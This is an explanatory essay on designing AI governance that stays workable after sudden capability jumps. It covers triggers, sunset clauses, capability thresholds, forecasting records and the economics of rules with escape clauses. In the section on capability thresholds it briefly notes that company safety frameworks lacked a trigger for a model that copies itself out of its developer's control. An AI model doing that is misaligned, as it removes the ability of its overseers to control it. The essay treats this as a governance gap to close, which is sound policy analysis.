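# Designing institutions that survive sudden jumps in AI capability

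## Sudden capability jumps and four ways to prepare for them

A capability jump is a rise in what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do that is much larger or faster than the earlier trend implied. Jumps are a problem for governance because lawmakers, regulators and companies write rules for current technology, which may change before they next revise those rules.

A jump in AI capability forced the European Union to revise its AI Act before it passed. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems by intended use, with strict duties for sensitive fields such as policing and light ones elsewhere. Then ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A single model could now answer a medical question, write a poem and produce software, so sorting by intended use no longer worked. Legislators added a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which was fairly easy because the Act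 was still a draft. If ChatGPT had come out two years later, they would have had to amend a law they had already passed.

Even people whose whole task is to describe AI have had trouble keeping up, though reports are much easier to revise than statutes. The International AI Safety Report, an expert survey backed by 30 countries, was planned as an annual publication, but shorter updates were soon added in between. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer, explains that reasoning models (systems that work through a problem step by step before answering) were still new when the 2025 report came out. By the first update, millions of people used them daily.

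### Three kinds of jump

A step is a single large rise in capability. Suppose the best model in March solves a tenth of a set of hard problems, and its successor in June solves nine-tenths. People can see a rise this large without statistics, but only once it has happened.

In a change of pace, the trend steepens. Each system is only somewhat better than the last, but the improvements come faster or grow larger. This takes time to confirm, because a few good results in a row can look like a new trend. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted several curves, such as a straight line and a hyperbola, to past results on four measures of ability, then checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures, which it attributed to reasoning models. *Jolting Technologies* (2025) considers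 a more extreme possibility, superexponential growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

A change in the pace of progress is worse than it looks because gains compound. If some measure of ability triples every year, a rule that goes two years without revision will apply to systems nine times as able, on that measure, as those that existed when it was written. If the measure grows tenfold a year, they will be a hundred times as able.

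A threshold effect occurs when smooth progress suddenly makes a new use possible. Suppose a task has a hundred steps, any single mistake ruins the result, and mistakes are independent. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the whole task 0.6% of the time (0.95 to the power of 100). At 99% per step it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time. The score per step rises by about five points with no break in the trend, but for a company deciding whether to hand over the task, the system goes from hopeless to practical. Real tasks are messier, because systems can catch some of their own mistakes, but the example shows how steady gains in accuracy can lead to a sudden jump in use.

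A monitoring office that follows only test scores will catch a step and, eventually, a change of pace, but may well miss a threshold effect. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that public bodies also track how long systems can work on their own, how they use tools and how reliable they are in particular fields. This is meant to show when a new kind of harm, or a new kind of delegation to machines, becomes plausible.

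### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general form of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still steer it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later the harms are plain, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Firms have invested in the technology, people have changed their habits, and it has gained political support, a process Collingridge called entrenchment.

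The early railways illustrate one side of the dilemma, control without knowledge. *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser in The Regulatory Review, recalls that the authorities worried about passengers running out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour but neglected exploding pressure vessels, which were far more dangerous. Cars illustrate the other side, knowledge without control, because manufacturers put millions of polluting cars on the road before governments began to clean them up. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report describes a similar "evidence dilemma", according to Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities*. Governments that act too slowly may expose citizens to harm, while those that act without technical understanding risk designing their measures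 badly.

Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that societies have controlled some risky technologies, so the dilemma does not make control impossible in every case. Some new technologies do harm in familiar ways. A novel factory process, for example, still emits pollutants whose chemistry is well known. Civil aviation and nuclear power are harder to analyse, but a few competent organisations run them, engineers can build in several layers of safety, and hardly anyone opposes strict control in principle. Risky scientific research also has strong controls, since public funders can impose a moratorium.

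Parson's list of hard cases is less comforting for AI. It includes harms whose mechanism scientists have only just discovered, as when they found that chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone, and risks that depend mostly on how people choose to use a technology. It also includes technologies so loosely defined that rules will tend to cover the wrong things, and Parson names AI as one of them.

In the typical environmental case Parson describes, regulation lagged behind the technology and then caught up. Parson counts this as success only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly during the lag. After a jump in AI capability, damage may occur before regulation catches up, so the good record of environmental regulation over the past half-century is weaker evidence about AI than it first appears.

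Genus and Stirling complain that scholars quote Collingridge's dilemma far more often than his remedies. The best known remedy is corrigibility, which means preferring decisions that people can reverse cheaply and quickly if they prove wrong. Others include keeping several technical options open and choosing options with low fixed costs when nobody knows what correcting a mistake would cost. Parson applies the idea to law, arguing that regulators who must impose controls while they still know little must be able to tighten, loosen or redirect them later.

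Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser go further and call the choice between acting now and waiting a false one, because legislators can always change a rule. But they also concede that agreement on regulation is hard to win and that institutions tend to favour stability over revision. So although legislators can amend a rule, they may never do it. Each of the four designs below is a way to make a change happen, or at least put it on the agenda, without relying on somebody to decide unprompted that it is time.

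### Four designs and what each depends on

Adaptive regulation uses rules that provide for their own monitoring, review and revision as evidence arrives. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends it as the default for new technologies because they keep changing and information about them is scarce at first. The AI Act is partly adaptive, since it allows the European Commission to update some of the Act's technical limits without full parliamentary approval (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025). Adaptive rules often include a review clause, which requires officials to re-examine a rule on a schedule but leaves it in force in the meantime.

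This design depends on officials having time to gather evidence, agree on what it means and rewrite the rule before the harm is done. That is realistic when progress is steady, but much less so after a sudden jump in capability. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* itself treats extreme outcomes separately, and recommends planning around scenarios so that officials have thought about such outcomes before there is any evidence of them.

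A sunset clause ends a rule or a body on a set date unless the legislature renews it. *Jolting Technologies* recommends such clauses because they force a fresh discussion of rules that may be obsolete. A review clause, by contrast, leaves the rule in force if nobody acts. A sunset clause therefore needs a legislature that can find the time and the votes before the deadline. Its date is also unrelated to when capability jumps happen, so if a jump comes a month after renewal, the clause will not prompt any discussion until the next term runs out.

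A trigger is a predefined condition that starts a predefined response. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany proposes that legislatures pass sets of such rules now, each taking effect only if its condition is met. If job losses mount, supplementary unemployment benefits or higher taxes on the rich would begin. If employment grows instead, workers would get better sick leave and companies would get fewer subsidies. Despite the paper's title, these rules are triggers, because the legislature fixes the responses beforehand. Politicians who disagree about where AI is heading can still agree on what to do in each case, and companies know in advance how the law would respond.

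A trigger must be tied to the right variable. Skladany suggests that such laws could cover a comprehensive set of paths AI might take, which seems optimistic. If railway authorities in the 1830s had followed this advice, they might have written a careful rule about whether passengers could breathe at speed but overlooked the danger from boilers.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous AI ability at which a developer or a law requires specified safeguards. For instance, if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must prevent customers from easily getting that help. The leading AI companies have adopted promises of this form, often called if-then commitments, in their frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards.

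A capability threshold needs a known danger and a test for it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues that tests for dangerous capabilities cannot reveal kinds of failure nobody has thought of. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) reports, for example, that the companies' frameworks had no explicit trigger for a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, or for psychological harm to vulnerable people who talk to a model for long periods.

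*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* favors a compute threshold, a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The number of operations is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the rule is meant to address. It is easy to count, and nobody has to identify the danger first. But the count is informative only while it tracks a model's ability, and a better training method can produce a jump by getting more ability from the same amount of computation.

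None of these designs suits every future. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* starts from the premise that governance should stay usable whether AI progress slows, continues at its present rate or speeds up greatly. Adaptive regulation works best when progress is steady. A sunset clause is most useful when progress has slowed or taken an unexpected direction and a rule no longer serves its purpose. Triggers and capability thresholds matter most when progress speeds up, and a trigger that never fires imposes few burdens beyond the measuring.

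### The six parts of a trigger

Every trigger, including a capability threshold, has six parts. If the drafters leave one blank, somebody will have to fill it in later, under pressure. The table works through a version of Skladany's unemployment example, with invented details.

| Part | What the drafters must settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | Which quantity or event counts | Employment in occupations that use AI heavily |
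| Measurement | Who measures it, how and how often | A monthly survey by the national statistics office |
| Level | The value that starts the response | 5% below the same month a year earlier |
| Response | What happens then | Extra weeks of unemployment benefit |
| Decision-maker | Who confirms that the variable has crossed the level | The chief statistician, without a vote in parliament |
| Condition for release | What ends the response | Six months in a row above the level |

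Skladany's sketch supplies the variable and the response, but triggers tend to go wrong in their other parts, such as the measure and the level. Employment, for example, is a lagging indicator, meaning that it shows a change only some time after it has happened. Testing a model before release gives earlier warning, but only about the abilities that the testers thought to examine. For the level, Skladany suggests sliding scales in some areas, so that restrictions tighten gradually as models become more powerful. This prevents one more point on a test from causing a large change in the restrictions, but it still requires a measure that keeps working as the models improve.

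A trigger can lose its force if the company it is meant to constrain also enforces it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) uses the US Food and Drug Administration's "predetermined change control plan" as a model for frontier AI policies. Under such a plan, the maker of a medical product that uses AI sets out in advance which later changes are acceptable. It can then make those changes without a fresh review each time, but anything outside the plan goes back to the regulator. Frontier AI policies could likewise fix their thresholds, test methods and conditions for outside review in advance. Companies' existing policies attempt something similar, but the companies enforce them on themselves. According to the paper, this removes the outside check that makes the medical version valuable. Skladany similarly objects that if-then commitments do not bind every developer and carry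 no penalties.

Drafters most easily forget the condition for release. Without one, an emergency measure can become permanent, or it can end whenever the people bound by it lose patience. A badly chosen condition is also a problem. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* reports Anthropic's position that a developer may lower its required safeguards if another developer passes the same capability threshold without them. This is an escape clause, a provision that permits departure from a commitment under stated conditions or at a stated cost. It has a competitive logic, but it ties release to a rival's behaviour, and the danger may be greater after the rival passes the threshold than it was before.

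### Three tests of survival

An institution survives a capability jump if people who can act on the change notice it in time, those responsible carry out the planned response, and the institution still serves its purpose afterwards. Continued existence is not enough, because an agency can keep its name, offices and budget long after it has stopped being useful.

An institution responds in time if it can notice a change, decide that it matters and put a response into effect before the harm occurs or the technology becomes entrenched. Suppose testers need two months to confirm a new ability, a board needs one month to decide and engineers need three to build the safeguards. The response then takes six months. If the ability spreads widely within four, the institution fails, even though nobody was slow by ordinary standards.

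It can be hard to judge whether people carried out the planned response, because they can change the plan. A company that raises a threshold just as its newest model approaches it may then comply fully with its own policy. But adaptive regulation is meant to be revised in light of evidence, so it helps to ask what prompted the change. New evidence about the danger is a better reason to move a threshold than the expense of the safeguards, which is a poor reason if the danger is the same.

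An institution can also lose its purpose while it keeps operating. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was renamed and given a narrower mandate, but Inspect, its freely available testing software, survived intact. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* regards this as only partial protection, since testing tools do little when no institution has the authority to act on the results. By the same test, a sunset clause works if it closes an office whose job has disappeared.

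## How often technology jumps, and how well people forecast it

If regulators could count on several years' warning before each capability jump, they could write new rules in time and would have little need for triggers. How much warning they can expect depends on how often progress breaks from its trend and whether forecasters see the break coming.

### Jumps in the history of technology

The research group AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden leaps to judge how likely abrupt progress in AI is. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results for 38 trends, including building height, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the highest temperature at which a material can carry electricity without resistance.

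The researchers fitted a straight line or an exponential curve to the earlier trend, then measured each leap by how many years that trend would have taken to reach the new record. They counted a leap as large if it represented more than a hundred years of progress, and as robust if Grace judged it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Ten events were both large and robust, and five more were robust but represented only ten to a hundred years. Another 48 departed from the fitted curve by at least ten years, but the trends behind them were too unclear for that to mean much.

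Nuclear weapons count as a jump because they were far more powerful than earlier explosives of the same weight. Explosives are usually compared by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of them. On this scale, explosives rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, and then the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500. The earlier rise amounts to one doubling every 500 years, and going from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11 doublings, so the jump equalled more than 5,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. This estimate depends heavily on the choice of curve, since a straight line gives about three million years. Grace suggests several possible reasons for the jump: physicists had only recently discovered fission, a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, and the Manhattan Project spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. However, Grace found no clear jump in explosive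 power per dollar.

AI Impacts offered a public bounty for examples of sudden leaps, so its sample of trends was not random and was bound to include many such leaps. Discover magazine's account of the offer used nuclear weapons to illustrate what a good submission would measure. About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump, and Grace treats that share as an upper bound, at best, for technology in general.

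Such jumps happened about once every thousand years in an average trend, but they accounted for about 14% of all the progress in it. The share of progress is the more relevant number for a field that makes a lot of progress every year.

Jumps also tended to coincide with a change in the rate of progress. The growth rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors was around 30 kelvin in 1986, passed 90 the following year and reached about 125 by 1988. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, the worst time to relax an emergency rule is just after a jump, when people are most likely to think the surprise is over.

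Some of the jumps were threshold effects, which offer the most hope of advance warning. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liners six years later, but it could not cross the Atlantic and so set no transatlantic record. Aeroplanes kept getting faster, and when one had the range to cross, in 1919, it did so about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Anyone who followed only the transatlantic record would have missed this progress until then. Grace makes the same point about intercontinental missiles. An observer who followed rocket speeds could have forecast the jump, because any rocket able to reach another continent has to travel far faster than a plane.

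### Measuring a jump in years

The AI Impacts measure expresses the size of a jump in years of earlier progress. If a quantity doubles every two years, a single 32-fold jump equals five doublings, or ten years of earlier progress.

The same step represents much less time on a fast trend. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a software task can take a human before the model's success rate falls to 50%. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that this horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles about every three and a half. A 32-fold step therefore represents less than 18 months of progress, down from about three years at the old pace.

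An AI system could become 32 times as capable overnight and still fall short of what AI Impacts calls a moderate jump. It is therefore a mistake to take comfort from the historical record. The two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, showed no substantial jump, but they had short histories and fast growth. Most legislatures could not keep up with 18 months of progress in one day, so regulators should compare the size of a jump with the time they need to respond.

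### Benchmark scores in 2025 and 2026

The most dramatic rise of 2026 was in scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March, humans could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November the foundation verified a score of 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

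This looks like a step, but smooth progress could have produced much the same result. If a model succeeds 1% of the time and its odds (successes divided by failures) double every month, it scores 14% after four months, 39% after six and 72% after eight. The odds grow at a constant rate, but the score rises slowly at first and then quickly. The history is also only eight months long, so there is no earlier trend to compare the rise with. Because the two setups differ by 30 points, a trigger tied to this test would fire at different times depending on which setup the drafters had named.

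FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI runs, has a longer record. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best score was 2% until OpenAI's reasoning model o3 raised it to 24%. That was a step, because a single model multiplied the odds of solving a problem by about 16. By the end of 2025, a year later, the score was 40.7% and the odds had slightly more than doubled. The score then reached 94% by September 2026, raising the odds more than twentyfold in nine months. I would call the 2026 rise a change of pace, though near the top of the scale a few problems can change the odds a lot.

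Scores on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, rose from about 5% at its launch in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). That leaves too few points for Tier 4 to measure another jump.

The design of a test can create an apparent change of pace or hide a real one. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's measure using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take a human 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Moving from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold gains, so a model that improves steadily will seem to improve unusually fast over the first range. WeirdML, the only one of four measures on which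 Epoch AI found no acceleration, may have hidden a real one. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers had not focused their recent training on working under such limits.

### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before its developer trains it further to solve problems and follow instructions. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, and the loss for a whole text is the average over all its words or word fragments. A probability of 50% gives a loss of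 0.69 and 60% gives 0.51, so a lower loss means better prediction.

In November 2026 OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, tested on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. This means the probability that a model typically gave to the right next fragment grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. The multiple depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

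This change of pace is still modest by the AI Impacts measure. Nine months at the new rate lowers the loss by about 0.117, which would have taken a little over five years at the old rate. That puts OpenAI about four and a half years ahead of its earlier trend, less than half the lead that Grace required for a moderate jump.

The break may also have an ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and used the research and computing power that had accumulated in the meantime. The data fit this reasonably well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3. If gw is right, part of the new pace comes from catching up and may not last.

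Mowshowitz also reports doubts about the measurement. The sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI changed how it splits text into fragments after GPT-4, and the figures may not correct for that. Longer fragments are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some early progress and made the later break look sharper than it was.

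According to Techkoll, two broad indexes of ability, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no break at the same time, which is harder to explain. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, and that improvements in this can raise test results with little change in loss. Two earlier OpenAI models support this explanation. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on that stage.

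A monitoring office would thus have missed the arrival of reasoning models if it had followed only loss, and the break of 2026 if it had followed only the indexes. It would also need to track companies separately, because the industry trend mostly followed whichever company was ahead. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page begun in 2024) that the slope of Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in 2024 because OpenAI's models began improving faster, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025.

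### How forecasters did

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including Todd's own. Many came from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18.

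Epoch AI's review of a separate survey about 2025 is kinder to forecasters. The table combines results from both.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% (survey median) | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| OSWorld (simple computer use), end of 2025 | 60% (survey median) | 72.6% | Epoch AI |
| Cybench (hacking tasks), end of 2025 | 62% (survey median) | 82% | Epoch AI |
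| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 | Todd |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 | Todd |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
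| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 | Todd |

The survey respondents forecast the 2025 FrontierMath score almost exactly, so forecasters can evidently do well over a single year. But Todd, forecasting in August 2025, predicted a lower score for the end of 2026 than AI reached at the end of 2025. The survey's clear misses were also underestimates, and the worst was about hacking, where a surprise is more dangerous than in mathematics.

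Todd blames much of the error on often forecasting halfway between the old trend and the faster one that had begun in 2024, because nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster one would continue. It did continue, so the misses in the table are not independent, and one mistaken belief about the pace of AI could produce most of them. Somebody who always predicts rapid progress would have scored well in these 18 months but might do badly in a slowdown.

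Forecasters also have trouble agreeing on what they are forecasting. For a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR tried to define a threefold acceleration in AI progress using growth in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports signs that some participants interpreted the concepts differently despite careful drafting. A legislature that used "acceleration" as a trigger would face the same difficulty, and opposing lawyers would dispute the definition.

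### Lead time and harm

It is safer to plan safeguards around the early end of the forecasts than around the median, and to start slow work, such as hiring testers and drafting legal powers, before any capability measure has moved. Safeguards timed to the panel's three-hour forecast would have arrived eight months late, and those timed to Todd's expectation that FrontierMath would reach 97% in 2030 more than three years late. Company leaders' predictions are useful as an early date, but they are a poor central estimate because the leaders have a commercial interest in optimism.

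Frequent measurement also helps, because at the present pace time horizons grow more than tenfold between annual reviews. But an office still has to choose what to test, and the history of flight suggests including abilities that are improving fast but do not yet matter because something else is missing, as range once was for aircraft.

These measurements don't show how much harm a jump will do. The steamship *Great Eastern* represented about 400 years of progress in ship size on AI Impacts' usual curves, but it lost money for years and its owners never filled its holds. Penicillin plainly mattered, yet it produced no jump in the figures for syphilis deaths. AI's effects have also been uneven. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes of pace in public discoveries around January 2026 and found that the discovery of software vulnerabilities had sped up sharply,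 mathematical results somewhat, and optimisations not dramatically. Todd notes that large effects on employment and economic output had not appeared by October, as most forecasters had expected.

Even the count of vulnerabilities does not measure harm directly, because defenders can use the same discoveries to repair their software before anyone attacks it. A benchmark score does not show who has access to a model, what they want to do with it or how well their targets can defend themselves. Records of attacks do reflect those things, but a response triggered by them will start after the first victims have been hurt.

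## Theory: when to bind yourself and when to keep discretion

Economists have studied the choice between rules and discretion for half a century, mostly in central banking. They found that discretion can produce worse results than a binding rule even when the person in charge is competent and well informed. This limits one argument for discretion over AI, which is that forecasters often miss capability jumps, so whoever is in charge when one comes will know far more than the people who drafted the rules.

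### Time inconsistency

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best today but stops being attractive when it is time to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate this with houses on a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built there, but once the houses exist, the government will find it worthwhile to protect them with dams and levees. Builders know this, so they build, and the government then pays for the levees.

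Suppose houses on a flood plain are worth 3 to their owners, a levee costs taxpayers 5, and a flood without one would do 8 in damage. Before anyone builds, the best outcome is an empty plain, because houses with a levee leave society 2 worse off. Once the houses are built, a levee at 5 is cheaper than a flood at 8. The government could keep people away if they believed it would never build a levee, since owners would then expect to lose 5 overall. But nobody believes this, because the government has no reason to keep refusing once people live there.

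Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if officials choose the best action at each date, taking past decisions as given and expecting later officials to do the same. Choosing this way ignores how people's decisions today depend on what they expect officials to do tomorrow. The result will therefore be worse than under a rule officials could not break, even if they agree on their goals, understand the effects of every measure and weigh the whole future correctly.

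Patents show that governments can sometimes solve the problem easily. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but doing so would discourage future inventions. Legislators therefore fix the length of a patent in advance. Bank regulation, which the primer *Time Consistency* lists among the main examples, is harder. Governments want banks to expect no rescue, but in a crisis a rescue usually looks cheaper than a collapse, and banks that expect to be rescued take more risk.

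AI regulation could easily run into the same problem as flood-plain policy, where people build houses because they expect the government to protect them later. If developers expect a regulator to tolerate any model that millions of people already use, they have a reason to release models early and discuss safeguards later. A company's pause commitment (a promise to stop training or deployment until required safeguards are in place) has a related weakness. The promise is easy to keep while the threshold is far away, but hardest to keep when the model is finished and competitors are close behind.

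Adaptive regulation relies on revising rules as evidence arrives, so not every change of plan is a case of time inconsistency. A good commitment therefore has to block changes that come from temptation and allow those that come from evidence. This is difficult because the person who wants a change will usually say it is based on evidence.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers frame this choice as one between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court or agency gives a standard its content afterwards. Kaplow treats the level of detail as a separate question, since a rule can be very simple and a court can weigh dozens of factors when it applies a standard.

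The choice between rules and standards depends largely on who has to gather the information, and how often. Lawmakers do this work once when they write a rule, whereas a standard leaves it to everyone subject to the law, and to the court in each dispute. Rules therefore tend to be better when the same situation comes up often, because drafting a rule once settles many cases. They also guide behaviour better when people can easily look up a rule but would struggle to predict a court's decision. Standards tend to be better for rare or very varied situations, where lawmakers writing detailed rules would spend a lot of effort on cases that never arise.

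A capability jump makes a detailed rule obsolete sooner, which weakens the case for writing one. Suppose a regulator would need 100 units of effort to work out exactly which tests a new model needs, while a general standard requiring "adequate" testing would take developers and courts 5 units per model to apply. The two take equal effort after 20 models. If a jump makes the rule obsolete after 12, the standard would have taken less effort. A standard also covers dangerous abilities that nobody thought to name, because failing to test for them can still count as inadequate testing.

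But a standard does little to solve time inconsistency, because officials decide later what it requires and can choose whatever suits them at the time. It also gives developers the least guidance just after a jump, when no court has yet ruled on anything similar. Combining detailed rules for routine cases with a broad duty for everything else is therefore more attractive than using either alone, provided that somebody can decide what the duty means before much harm occurs.

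### A rule with a costly way out

Central banks need both a commitment and some freedom to break it. In Kydland and Prescott's model, inflation lowers unemployment only when it is higher than people expected. Officials are tempted to raise inflation unexpectedly, but workers and employers anticipate this and build the extra inflation into wages. Inflation ends up higher, and unemployment is no lower. A strict rule of stable prices would prevent this, but it would also stop the bank from responding to a severe recession.

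The economist Susanne Lohmann proposed a compromise in 1992, which Mihov and Sibert (2002) describe in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*. The government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does, and leaves the bank alone in ordinary times. It can override the bank but incurs a penalty for doing so, so it will do this only after a very large shock. The banker knows this and responds to large shocks to avoid an override. Lohmann showed that if the government sets both the banker's preferences and the penalty correctly, society does better than it would with either an independent banker who shares its preferences or an inflation-averse one whom the government cannot override.

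Suppose one agency decides how many months each new AI model must wait for extra testing. The right delay, z, is 1 month in ordinary times (probability 0.95) and 10 months after a capability jump (probability 0.05). Society's loss is the square of the error, so a delay 2 months too long or too short gives a loss of 4. The agency prefers a delay 2 months longer than the right one, because the public blames it for accidents but not for benefits that arrive late.

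Under a rigid rule of no delay, the error is 1 month in ordinary times and 10 months after a jump. Under full discretion, the agency chooses a delay of 3 months in ordinary times and 12 months after a jump, so it is always off by 2 months. The third design keeps the rule of no delay but lets the agency break it for a penalty of 16, so the agency follows the rule in ordinary times and imposes a 12-month delay after a jump.

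| Design | Loss in ordinary times | Loss after a jump | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid rule of no delay | 1 | 100 | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95 |
| Full discretion | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Rule with an escape cost of 16 | 1 | 4 + 16 = 20 | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 |

In ordinary times the agency wants 3 months and the rule gives it 0, so by its own reckoning it loses 3 squared, or 9, by following the rule. After a jump it wants 12 months, and the loss is 144. Any escape cost between 9 and 144, including 16, therefore leads the agency to follow the rule in ordinary times and drop it after a jump. If the escape cost is below 9, the agency drops the rule in ordinary times too, and the design becomes discretion with an added escape cost. If it is above 144, the agency keeps the rule even in a real emergency.

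A rigid rule of zero is a weak comparison, because the best fixed delay is 1.45 months, the average of z. That delay has an expected loss of 3.85, slightly lower than under discretion. But a better rule also improves the escape clause. If the rule is 1 month and the escape cost is still 16, the expected loss falls to 1.

Real shocks come in more than two sizes. Flood and Isard (1988), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, work through a case in which shocks of every size up to some maximum are equally likely and society cares equally about output and stable prices. A rule that officials can override at a penalty is best whenever the distortion that tempts them is smaller than the largest possible shock. By their formula, officials should follow the rule about 62% of the time if the distortion is half the size of the largest shock, and only 17% of the time if it is a tenth. If the distortion is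 larger than any possible shock, a rigid rule is best, because no emergency is bad enough to justify trusting the officials.

### Who pays, and what everyone expects

The escape cost has to hurt the person who decides. In the table, the 16 is a loss to society, as it would be if the agency had to hold a long and expensive inquiry. If the agency's head gave up part of a salary and the money went to the treasury, society would lose nothing from the penalty, and the expected loss would be 1.15. When society bears the cost, the design beats discretion only if the cost is below 57, even though the agency would behave correctly at costs up to 144. Flood and Isard suggest smaller bonuses or "endless Congressional testimony" as penalties. They think governments may have to find the right severity by experiment.

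Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, shows that even a penalty of the right size can fail. In the paper's example, a government promises to keep its currency at a fixed rate but can devalue at a political cost. If workers expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages. The higher wages raise unemployment at the fixed rate, which makes devaluation more tempting, so a smaller shock is enough to cause one. Depending on what people expect, the same escape clause can therefore lead to a good outcome, in which the government devalues only in emergencies, or a bad one. In the bad outcome, unemployment and real interest rates can stay high for long periods without a devaluation, and the country would have been better off with a rate it could never change.

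The testing agency example has no such feedback because z does not depend on what developers expect, though in practice it might. Developers who expect an agency to waive a safeguard will plan their products and spending around the waiver, so a refusal does more damage than if they had never expected a waiver, as in the flood plain example. A penalty on the agency is more likely to work if the agency also refuses a few early requests, while a refusal would still do little damage.

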